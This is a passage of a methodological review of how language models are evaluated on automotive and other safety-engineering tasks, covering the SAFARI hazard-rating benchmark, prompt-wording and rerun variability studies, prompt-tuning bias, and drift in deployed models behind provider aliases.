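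The accuracy gains may not be improvements. Reasoning lowered the macro-F1 for severity and for controllability in all nine models, yet ASIL accuracy rose in at least six of them. A model that rates severity and controllability worse can still get the ASIL right more often if it chooses QM more often, and the nine models together did choose it more often. They gave QM to 14.9 per cent of the records that the experts had rated A, B or C when they had examples only, and to 41.0 per cent with reasoning. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. In a real project, an error like this would mean that engineers apply no special safety measures to a hazard that needs strict ones. Because the rates are pooled, they don't show how much of Qwen3.5-122B's gain came from answering QM more often.

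Reasoning did help with the time estimates, where the average error fell for eight of the nine models. It was GPT-5.5 whose error grew.

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting has limited benefits for this work and often makes the ratings worse. But they tried only one wording of the request for reasoning, and another might have changed the scores. They also chose the three examples by retrieval, and when every record concerns the same malfunction, the retrieved examples may be very similar to the test record. A program that copied the ASIL of the most similar example would have shown how much of the few-shot score came from this similarity.

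### Expert ratings as the correct answer

All these scores assume that the experts' ratings are right. Khastgir and colleagues ran a workshop to test how far experts agree. Twelve people who worked in automotive safety formed three groups of four and rated two hazardous events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist. In the first round, one group rated this event A, another B and the third C. After some participants changed groups, two groups rated it C and the third rated it QM.

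The participants then received written rules for severity and controllability. At first the three groups still gave three different levels for each event. After another reshuffle, they agreed on ASIL A for the second event, unintended braking, but not for the first. Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure varied more than severity or controllability for the collision with a pedestrian. Experts may agree more about ordinary cars, since controllability normally depends on what a driver can do and the pod had no driver.

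Becker and colleagues had the same trouble with an electric car's accelerator control. Their analysts disagreed about exposure and controllability, and they found no public statistics to settle the controllability ratings. In an example close to the SAFARI malfunction, they rated uncontrolled propulsion in heavy traffic at 100 to 130 km/h as E4, S3 and C3, which gives ASIL D. For a front-wheel-drive car they would have chosen C2, which gives ASIL C.

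This example raises two problems for SAFARI. First, the input fields don't include which wheels the motor drives or how much torque it can produce. The engineers in the workshops presumably knew their own vehicle, so they could rate controllability with information the models lacked. Second, SAFARI includes motorway situations, yet its experts never gave ASIL D. That may be correct for these cars, whose motors may be weak or whose drivers may have had more room to react. But Khastgir and colleagues point out that companies prefer lower levels because higher ones raise development costs, which can bias the ratings. A model that follows the public US example would lose marks whether the experts were right or biased.

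The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts the ratings of these companies' engineers. This is useful to those companies, but it isn't the same as rating the risk correctly. Engineers from another company could rate some of the test records using only the eleven fields, which would show how large the difference is.

### Many records, one malfunction

Wu and colleagues deliberately used a single malfunction to test whether models could reason about the driving situation. With the failure fixed, differences in the ratings must come from the situation. For this question, 1,000 test records are plenty. They are also enough to measure errors on uncommon levels, such as the share of ASIL C records rated as QM, for which five cases would be too few.

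The benchmark's size helps much less with claims about hazard analysis in general. Becker and colleagues identified seven hazards for the accelerator control system alone, and uncontrolled propulsion is only one of them. The design effect from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much variety matters. If the correlation between records about the same malfunction were 0.037, as for Qiu's programming tasks, 1,000 records about one malfunction would be equivalent to about 26 independent ones. With 20 records on each of 50 malfunctions, they would be equivalent to about 590. Nobody has measured the real correlation for hazard records. If it were 0.74, as for the mathematics templates, the figures would be about 1 and 66, so covering more malfunctions would still help a lot.

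Other engineering benchmarks have far fewer cases but cover a wider range of engineering work. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write SysML design models from a description. *SLR-Eval* (2026) covers software specifications, using real proposals that a project's maintainers discussed at length and eventually accepted.

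| Benchmark | Cases | Breadth | Source of the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFARI (Wu and colleagues) | 3,000 | One car malfunction | Company records that two engineers reviewed |
| SysMBench (Jin and colleagues) | 151 | 13 domains, with 108 cases in one of them | Public teaching materials |
| *SLR-Eval* | 58 | Seven software projects | Maintainers' comments on past proposals |

SysMBench is less broad than it looks. Its largest domain is vehicle traffic, and ten of the 13 domains have four cases or fewer. The references are public, so contamination is a risk. Two graduate students wrote the descriptions from the finished system models and made sure the descriptions covered everything in them, which gives a language model more help than real requirements would. Even so, the best F1 was only 62 per cent, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven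 Iterative Refinement* (2026) later ran four newer models on the same 151 descriptions and counted 604 cases, but these covered only 151 different design problems.

The 58 tasks in *SLR-Eval* come from varied projects, including Linux and React, with eight to ten tasks from each. Its criteria reflect objections that experts raised in discussions, although language models extracted the criteria and researchers then checked them.

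Some kinds of engineering can be benchmarked without an expert's answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) has tasks from nine engineering domains, such as designing a controller or a circuit, and scores each design by whether it meets performance requirements. A controllability rating can't be tested in a comparable way unless researchers put many drivers in a simulator and count how many avoid the collision.

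Providers have released newer models since the SAFARI test, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Engineering benchmark scores can date quickly. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, notes that leading models already score above 80 per cent on the second level of the earlier benchmark EngiBench. Anyone can rerun SAFARI on a newer model, because Wu and colleagues have published the records. But future models may be trained on those records, a risk that *PLE* guards against by keeping some of its tasks private. If a newer model does much better on SAFARI, researchers will need unpublished hazard records to find out whether it has learned to rate hazards or was trained on the answers.

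## Controlled experiments: rewording the prompt and rerunning it

Wu and colleagues found that asking for reasoning changed which of their nine models was most accurate, but they worded that request in only one way. Researchers have to write several wordings of the same request and run each one several times to separate the effect of a prompting strategy from the effect of its wording, and both from chance. Most of the evidence on wording comes from exam questions, because a program can mark thousands of answers to them.

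### Telling a wording effect from chance

Suppose a researcher writes five versions of the request for the press's safety case, all containing the same facts, and a rater scores each output from 1 to 5 without knowing which version produced it. One wording averages 3.0 over four runs and another averages 3.5. If scores for the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.6 across runs, each average has a standard error of 0.6/√4 = 0.3, and their difference has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.5. With 16 runs of each wording, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.21, and the same gap would be good evidence that wording matters, at least for this press.

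*ReJump* (2025), a study of how language models reason, divides the standard deviation of a score across three wordings by its standard deviation across three runs of one wording. A ratio near 1 means that rewording moves the score no more than rerunning does. But with only three scores behind each standard deviation, the ratio is very noisy. If scores are normally distributed and wording has no effect, the ratio will still exceed 4.4 one time in 20.

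The wordings must also mean the same thing, and programs are bad at checking this. "The press can close while a hand is inside" and "The press cannot close while a hand is inside" would probably get a high cosine similarity. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, cite an earlier finding that 38 per cent of automatically altered texts had changed meaning despite high similarity scores. For their own test of 16 models, they generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions. They kept a rewording only if a program trained to recognise logical consequence judged that the rewording and the original each followed from the other. A model judge and a clinical expert then checked the remaining rewordings.

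Alkaeed and colleagues found that models trained for medicine were not consistently more stable than general models of the same family and size. A change in a model's confidence did not reliably indicate whether its answer had changed. Their checking procedure would be easy to copy for safety cases, because a study needs only a handful of wordings, which one engineer could read in a few minutes.

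### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw of the next token but not the rounding differences that Baltes and colleagues describe. These arise because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

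A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and a provider's servers handle several customers' requests in one batch. The order of additions, and so the rounding error, can therefore depend on other customers' requests. These differences matter only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, but that happens many times in a long safety case.

Many providers let users set a *seed*, the starting number for the random draws, but this doesn't guarantee identical output. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, sent their requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers. They report that OpenRouter applies seeds only on a best-effort basis and may send identical requests to different machines.

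How much of the variation comes from reruns depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on every model. A program counted the ideas and scored their originality, and the researchers split the variance into its sources.

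| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Pairing of a particular model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Reruns of the same prompt on the same model | 11% | 34% |

For the number of ideas, the variance between reruns is eight times the variance between prompts, so a researcher with one run per prompt would mostly be measuring chance. Averaging about eight runs of each prompt would only bring the variance from reruns down to the level of the variance between prompts. The 36 per cent figure for originality overstates the effect of wording, because only four of the ten prompts were small changes to the basic request, such as rephrasing it or adding typing errors. Five used a different prompting strategy, such as giving an example or telling the model to act as a highly creative person.

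Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation of why rewording changes the output at all. A model's layers each turn the prompt into a list of numbers, *h*. For two prompts with the same meaning, the change in the log probability of the next token is at most roughly

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here Δh is the difference between the two lists, and ∇ log p measures how steeply the log probability changes as h changes. In an image classifier, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 to about 70 by the last layers.

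The formula is an approximation for small distances, so it is unreliable at a distance of 70. It also gives only an upper limit, and a high upper limit doesn't show that the actual change is large. Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This supports their account, although two prompts with the same internal state should give similar outputs under almost any explanation. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for much larger models.

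### Exam questions in other words

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews early experiments that found large effects from changing the prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between equivalent prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing could change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

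The 76 points is a maximum, and the gap between the best and worst prompt grows with the number of prompts tried. If scores differ only by chance, ten of them will span about three standard deviations on average, compared with about one for two scores. Providers have also long since replaced the models in these experiments.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on newer models. It took eight public benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, and altered the questions in four ways: making word-level changes such as typing errors and split words; putting spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt; adding context such as personas and emotional phrases; and paraphrasing the question. A model judge and three annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8 per cent of them still contained everything needed for the answer.

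For five of the eight models, the table shows how many points of accuracy each lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
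| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline drop of about 21 per cent came from padding the prompts given to a small model. Paraphrasing, which is closest to two engineers writing the same request separately, lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with reasoning set to the minimum. They also had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, and they point out that a model's tidy rewording may be easier for another model to read than a person's.

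Romanou and colleagues also found that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six models with downloadable weights in 63 per cent of cases. The ranking left out the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these changes may be rerun noise, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and models with nearly equal scores can swap places on any rerun. They estimate that prompt changes account for about half the total variance for most of the downloadable models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones, but acknowledge that these figures are upper bounds because they include rerun noise. Guessing also raises the figures, since a model that guesses can get a hard question right in one wording and wrong in the next.

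In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) studied changes of vocabulary and changes of grammar separately. They tested 23 models at temperature 0 on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SQuAD (finding the answer in a passage) and AMEGA (free-form answers about medical cases). One program replaced words with synonyms. Another kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive.

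| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, out of 100) | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD (F1, out of 100) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA (guideline score, out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The synonyms sometimes changed the meaning as well as the wording. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation changes from "Hierarchy of needs", which is the theory's name, to "Ladder of necessities". The researchers had told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always do so. Some of the 7.7 points therefore come from questions that the rewriting damaged.

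Damaged questions may also help to explain why larger models' scores fell more on MMLU. Removing the theory's name can lower the score of a model that knows it, whereas the smallest model scored only 13 per cent to begin with, so its score had little room to fall. On the other two benchmarks, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

Rankings on MMLU hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.98 after the synonym changes and 0.99 after the grammar changes. On both SQuAD and AMEGA, tau was 0.87 after the grammar changes, and one model rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD. A company choosing between models ranked next to each other could easily pick a different one after a rewording.

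The strongest warnings come from medicine, but the data behind one of them are weak. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, concludes that rewording can change diagnoses and make models unreliable for clinicians. The study used 100 samples per condition and five older models, including GPT-3.5. The share of valid responses was 98 to 99 per cent for the original prompts, about 96 per cent after word changes and 93 to 95 per cent after sentence changes. Alkaeed does not report testing whether rerunning the original prompts would have changed the figures as much. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument.

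### An exam on which the prompt made no difference

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, got the opposite result on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Ku gave three prompts to each of eight models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. In the first prompt, Ku simply asked for the answer. In the second, Ku told the model to act as an expert instructor and work through the options in steps, and in the third, to give only the letter of the answer. The prompts differ in strategy as well as wording, which should make a difference in results easier to find.

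A test may find no significant difference only because its sample is too small to detect one. Ku therefore also ran *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 percentage points. Each model had nine comparisons, apparently three pairs of prompts, each compared on the whole exam and on each of its two parts. The scores below are for 1,037 questions from ten past exams.

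| Model | Plain question | Expert role | Letter only | Comparisons shown equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 of 9 |
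| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 of 9 |

None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between the prompts. The only significant difference on an individual part of the exam was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on logical reasoning with the expert role (p = .009).

Ku had first run the three prompts on a newer exam of 77 questions, where the last model in the table scored 53, 60 and 70 per cent, a significant difference (p = .010). On the 1,037 questions, the difference was not significant (p = .617). Ku had tested eight models, and even if prompts made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one p-value of .010 or less among eight tests would be about 8 per cent. Anyone who had stopped after the first exam would have recommended the letter-only prompt because of a 13-question gap.

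The strong models had little room to improve. GPT-5 got only about a dozen questions wrong, so no prompt could have raised its score by more than 1.2 points. Rerunning the model seems to have changed its score more than rewording the prompt did, unless other settings also changed between experiments. In another of Ku's experiments, GPT-5 answered every question five times, and its first answers scored 97.3 per cent, 1.5 points below the 98.8 in the table. The scores for the three prompts differed by only 0.2 points.

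Reasoning may also explain why GPT-5's scores were steady here but fell 5.7 points under paraphrasing in the *Brittlebench* test, where it barely reasoned. Nobody has tested this directly, but when Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step on questions with word-level errors, the average loss shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

### From a single letter to a whole document

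Rewording a multiple-choice prompt can change a model's reasoning without changing its answer, so the score can miss much of the variation. In a safety case, the argument is part of the output. The model has to choose a top goal, decide whether to argue by hazard or by the clauses of a standard, pick the evidence and connect it all. If a reworded prompt has a 2 per cent chance of changing each of 30 such choices, the chance that all 30 stay the same is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. Early choices also constrain later ones, so one change near the top can replace a whole branch.

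More variation in the text of a safety case doesn't have to mean more variation in quality, because two different safety cases may be equally good. The long medical answers in the study by Kostić and colleagues lost only about 1 point out of 50 when the questions changed. Each answer was scored on many separate criteria, so small gains and losses could cancel out. A safety case score based on counting matching nodes would probably be steady for the same reason, even if the argument changed in a way that would matter to an engineer.

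*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12,000 open-ended instructions. One model wrote ten variants of each, a second answered all 132,000 prompts, originals included, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Prompts with precise technical terms and explicit instructions, such as "compare and contrast", gave steadier answers. This is mildly encouraging for engineers, whose requests are full of technical terms.

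But some of the variants added irrelevant background or deliberate ambiguity, so they were not just rewordings. Xie and colleagues also describe a "scaling law", in which instructions with higher average scores have less variable ones. A scale that stops at 100 produces much of this pattern by itself. Ten answers that score 95 and one that scores 40 have an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 17, so a single failure lowers the average and widens the spread.

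### Rerunning a hazard analysis tool

Tetteh and colleagues came closer to engineering practice with a tool that carries out STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control actions. The model proposes the losses, hazards and controllers, and an ordinary program then creates one blank for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each blank or explain why it doesn't apply. The prompt also contains a list of principles, which the researchers call a constitution. One of them bans inventing safety standards.

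They ran the tool with models from five vendors on three systems: automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump, and automatic drone landing. All runs used temperature 0. They repeated the analysis with two more seeds for every vendor except OpenAI. The table shows the number of unsafe control actions, with the standard deviation over the repeats.

| Model | Emergency braking | Infusion pump | Drone landing | Average of the three, first seed |
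|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 152 ± 4 | 207 ± 12 | 212 ± 14 | 183 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 112 ± 0 | 120 ± 0 | 72 ± 0 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 ± 6 | 99 ± 2 | 96 ± 23 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 ± 5 | 64 ± 4 | 60 ± 7 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | not rerun | not rerun | not rerun | 45 |

The gap between 45 and 183 is far too large for rerun noise to explain. However, no safety engineer judged whether Claude Sonnet 4's extra entries were real hazards or repetitions, so the gap doesn't show that it wrote the best analysis. The number of blanks depends on how many controllers and control actions a model proposes, so a model that splits one command into three will automatically report more unsafe actions.

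These repeats also show that a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical results. A seed affects only random draws, and there shouldn't be any at temperature 0, so the differences between seeds must come mostly from the hardware, the routing or the provider's handling of the settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same counts every time, but its text may still have differed.

Rerunning also overturned one of Tetteh and colleagues' own findings. They had used the tool to analyse itself and counted how many of eight governance principles, such as keeping a log of every request, appeared in the analysis. An exploratory run, with settings that allowed random variation, had suggested that all eight appeared only when the prompt contained the fullest constitution. When they reran the experiment at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, six principles appeared when the prompt had no constitution, the most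 for any prompt, and three appeared when it had the fullest one.

That reversal was also partly due to chance. Over three seeds, the averages were 4.7 with no constitution (standard deviation 1.5) and 3.0 with the fullest one. The researchers reported the failure and dropped the claim. If they had published after the exploratory run, readers could not have known that the claim would fail.

The tool also compares analyses from different models. The first version matched the labels of the entries, so it reported 100 per cent disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The next version divided the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and counted a score above 0.4 as a match. For example, "The controller applies the brakes too late for a pedestrian" and "The braking command comes too late when a person is crossing" describe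 the same danger, but without filler words they share only "late" out of ten distinct words. They score 0.1, so the program would treat them as two different dangers.

Tetteh and colleagues checked the word matching against a program that compares meaning, whose match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points higher. They treat the program's rate as an upper bound. It is probably too high, since such a program may also pair "brakes too late" with "brakes too early", and the true agreement lies between the two rates. The same problem would affect any rewording experiment. If a new prompt makes the model write "person" instead of "pedestrian", a word-matching score will fall even though the hazard analysis is the same.

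The team varied the model, the seed, the constitution and the length of the system description, but they didn't test wording separately. Their longest description, at 490 words, also included more technical detail than their shortest, at 66. The other engineering studies compared prompting strategies but used only one wording for each. The closest test of wording alone is in *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of security-testing tasks, which involve trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *PentestEval* tested one paraphrase of each prompt template and concluded that sensitivity was limited. On one measure, though, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall (the share of the correct items found) fell from 0.41 to 0.25, while its precision rose from 0.32 to 0.39. One paraphrase is too few to show whether wording or chance caused these changes.

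The computing for a proper test on safety cases would cost little. Five systems, five wordings and three runs of each combination make 75 outputs, and Tetteh and colleagues spent only tens of dollars on all their experiments. The main expense would be paying engineers to read the 75 safety cases. At least two engineers would have to read each one to show how far raters agree.

### Tuning a prompt on the cases that score it

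Researchers rarely use the first prompt they write. They run it, see, for example, that the model has left out the evidence, add a sentence asking for it and run the prompt again. If they report the final prompt's score on the same cases, it will usually be too high, because they kept the changes that happened to suit those cases.

Suppose ten wordings are equally good and a researcher runs each once on four reference cases, with scores from 0 to 1. The earlier example used variances of 0.01 for the pairing of a wording with a case and 0.02 for chance between runs. With those values, each wording's average over the four cases has a standard deviation of √(0.03/4) ≈ 0.087 around the wordings' shared true score. The highest of the ten averages is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations above that score, so the winning wording would appear about 0.13 better than it is. With ten wordings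 and 50 cases, this overestimate would be about 0.04. With four cases and 100 wordings, which an automatic search can easily try, it would be about 0.22.

Real wordings differ in quality, and tuning can find a better one, but a wording that suits one case often doesn't suit the next. In four models that Sadrieh tested, the pairing of phrasing and example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability in the score for a single example, and one phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) also addresses the difficulty of ranking prompts from noisy scores. In Arawjo's customer-support test, the top prompt on 20 messages was often not the best one overall.

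The study of safety case patterns has a mild form of this problem. The raters scored only the best of the eight prompt versions, on the same four systems where it had performed best, so their ratings may be higher than the prompt would get on a new system.

Researchers can avoid this selection error by setting some cases aside until the prompt is final. With five cases, they can tune on four, score the fifth, and repeat with each case left out in turn. Tuning must start afresh in every round, which is hard for people because they can't forget what they learned from the left-out case in earlier rounds. A different engineer could tune the prompt in each round. A simpler method is to write several wordings before seeing any output and report their average score. That average has no selection error, and it better reflects the results an engineer would get with an untuned prompt.

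Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard, and did not use them when writing the principles in the prompt. The principles specific to hazard analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general list about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Tuning the prompt on those requests can't have inflated the score. But the same team wrote the principles, the requests and the marking scheme, and no practising safety engineer has yet scored the answers independently.

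## Tracking deployed models: how the same name comes to mean a different model

Comparing two prompts only works if the same model answered both. Suppose a researcher sends one wording of the press prompt to "gpt-4" in March and another in June. If the second safety case is better, the new wording may be the reason, or OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name.

### Four kinds of change

The best-documented change is a provider pointing an alias at a new snapshot. On 13 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved gpt-realtime-mini and several other aliases to December 2025 snapshots, and told users which dated names to use if they needed the old versions. Some aliases move often. OpenAI announced a new version of chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on six dates between May and November 2026.

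A provider could also change the model behind a dated name without telling anyone. In *Does choosing GPT4o as a model for an Open AI assistant*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user complained that OpenAI had altered dated snapshots after releasing them, but gave no test results. Such complaints are hard to check because a change in the hardware or software that runs the model can produce the same symptoms.

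Such *serving* changes do not alter the model's weights. A provider may send requests to different machines, store the model's numbers with fewer digits to save money, or edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions before the user's request. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes faults that Anthropic found in its own service in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and another fault put stray characters into the output, while the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault that had made them worse at understanding images and advised users to rerun their evaluations. Tests of either model on drawings of safety cases during those three days would have partly measured the fault.

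The last kind of change is retirement, after which requests to the model fail.

| Event | What a user can detect | What a user can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Provider moves an alias | A new dated name in the reply, if the provider returns one, or a changelog entry | How the new snapshot differs |
| Provider changes the model without notice | Different answers to old prompts | Whether the weights or the serving changed |
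| Provider changes the serving | Sometimes a new system fingerprint or a changelog entry, otherwise only different answers | Which component changed |
| Provider retires the model | An error message | How the old model would have answered a new prompt |

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence of drift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same eight tasks at a temperature of 0.1. OpenAI has long since replaced these models, but the study shows how hard it is to say what has changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the tasks.

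| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy numbers" (500) | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Code that runs exactly as written (50) | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| The same code without the surrounding text (50) | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| Questions that need several facts (7,405) | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |

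These differences are between two dated snapshots, so users would encounter them when an alias moves from one to the other. They aren't evidence that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version, but Chishti and colleagues cite the fall in runnable code as a change "without any version change".

A more dramatic figure from the first version of the study made headlines. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 had correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4 per cent in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. They tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly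 always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which produced the 84.0 and 51.1 per cent in the table. This fixed the one-sided test but did not fully answer the objection. They drew the composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84 per cent, the same as GPT-4 in March. The score therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 used such a rule.

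The critics also noted that the June version of GPT-4 had lost marks on code because it wrapped its programs in formatting symbols for displaying code on a web page, which the testing site rejected. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of working programs rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June, so GPT-4 had become better at the programming itself. On the questions that need several facts, it was the March version that often failed to follow the format the surrounding software expected, and it scored 1.2 per cent. A program that reads safety cases as structured prose could likewise mark a good case as a failure if a new snapshot began with a friendly introductory sentence.

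Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes mainly from its initial training, from its behaviour, which providers adjust cheaply and often. The study found that behaviour had changed but found no evidence of lost capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this finding helps users little, because a change in behaviour alone may stop a prompt that worked in March from working in June.

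The effect of step-by-step prompting also depended on the snapshot, so advice based on the March versions would have been wrong for both models by June. In March, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on prime numbers from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent. In June the request made almost no difference (51.0 and 51.1 per cent) because the model did not follow it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. With GPT-3.5, the request did not help in March but added 15.8 points in June.

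Chen and colleagues estimated rerun noise for GPT-3.5 by asking each version the same 1,506 survey questions twice. Between runs, 2.8 per cent of the March version's answers differed, and 7.0 per cent of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27 per cent of the answers changed, far more than rerunning alone would produce. They gave no such baseline for GPT-4 or for the other seven tasks.

Average scores can also hide much of the change between versions. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by about 4.5 points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

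### What happened on 20 November 2024

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tracked how well OpenAI models predicted the bandgap of compounds from their chemical formulas over the 18 months to December 2025. A bandgap is the energy, in electronvolts (eV), needed to free an electron to carry current through a material. The reference values come from physics calculations, so the results don't depend on raters. The prompts and test compounds stayed the same throughout. For each model, the table shows the average error (a root mean square error) and how far the error at any one date strayed from that average.

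| Model | Largest deviation from the average | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| A GPT model trained further on bandgap data | 13% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 1.3 |

For GPT-4o, the 43 per cent jump is about 0.8 eV. Venugopal and colleagues attribute it to a single undocumented update on 20 November 2024 that took effect within a day.

OpenAI announced a new snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, on that date, and Venugopal and colleagues cite OpenAI's page about it. But releasing a snapshot doesn't change which model an alias points to. The announcement didn't mention the alias gpt-4o, and users in *Feedback on gpt-4o-2024-11-20* and *Does choosing GPT4o as a model for an Open AI assistant* wrote that gpt-4o still pointed to the August snapshot. Their posts are undated and unofficial, but they agree with each other.

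If these users were right, a move of the gpt-4o alias on 20 November can't explain the jump. The researchers may have switched to the new snapshot by name, or they may have been calling chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. Willison (2025), a software developer, calls that alias risky to build on because it tends to change without warning. The exact model name used for each measurement would settle the question, but the article doesn't give it. The evidence fits a switch between documented snapshots better than a secret change to a fixed one, though how the switch happened is unknown.

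The smaller deviations are harder to interpret. The researchers took the most common of ten answers for each compound, which reduces chance variation, but they didn't report how much the error varied between two measurements of an unchanged model. They also left out any compound for which none of the ten answers was readable, so a change in answer format could alter which compounds counted towards the score.

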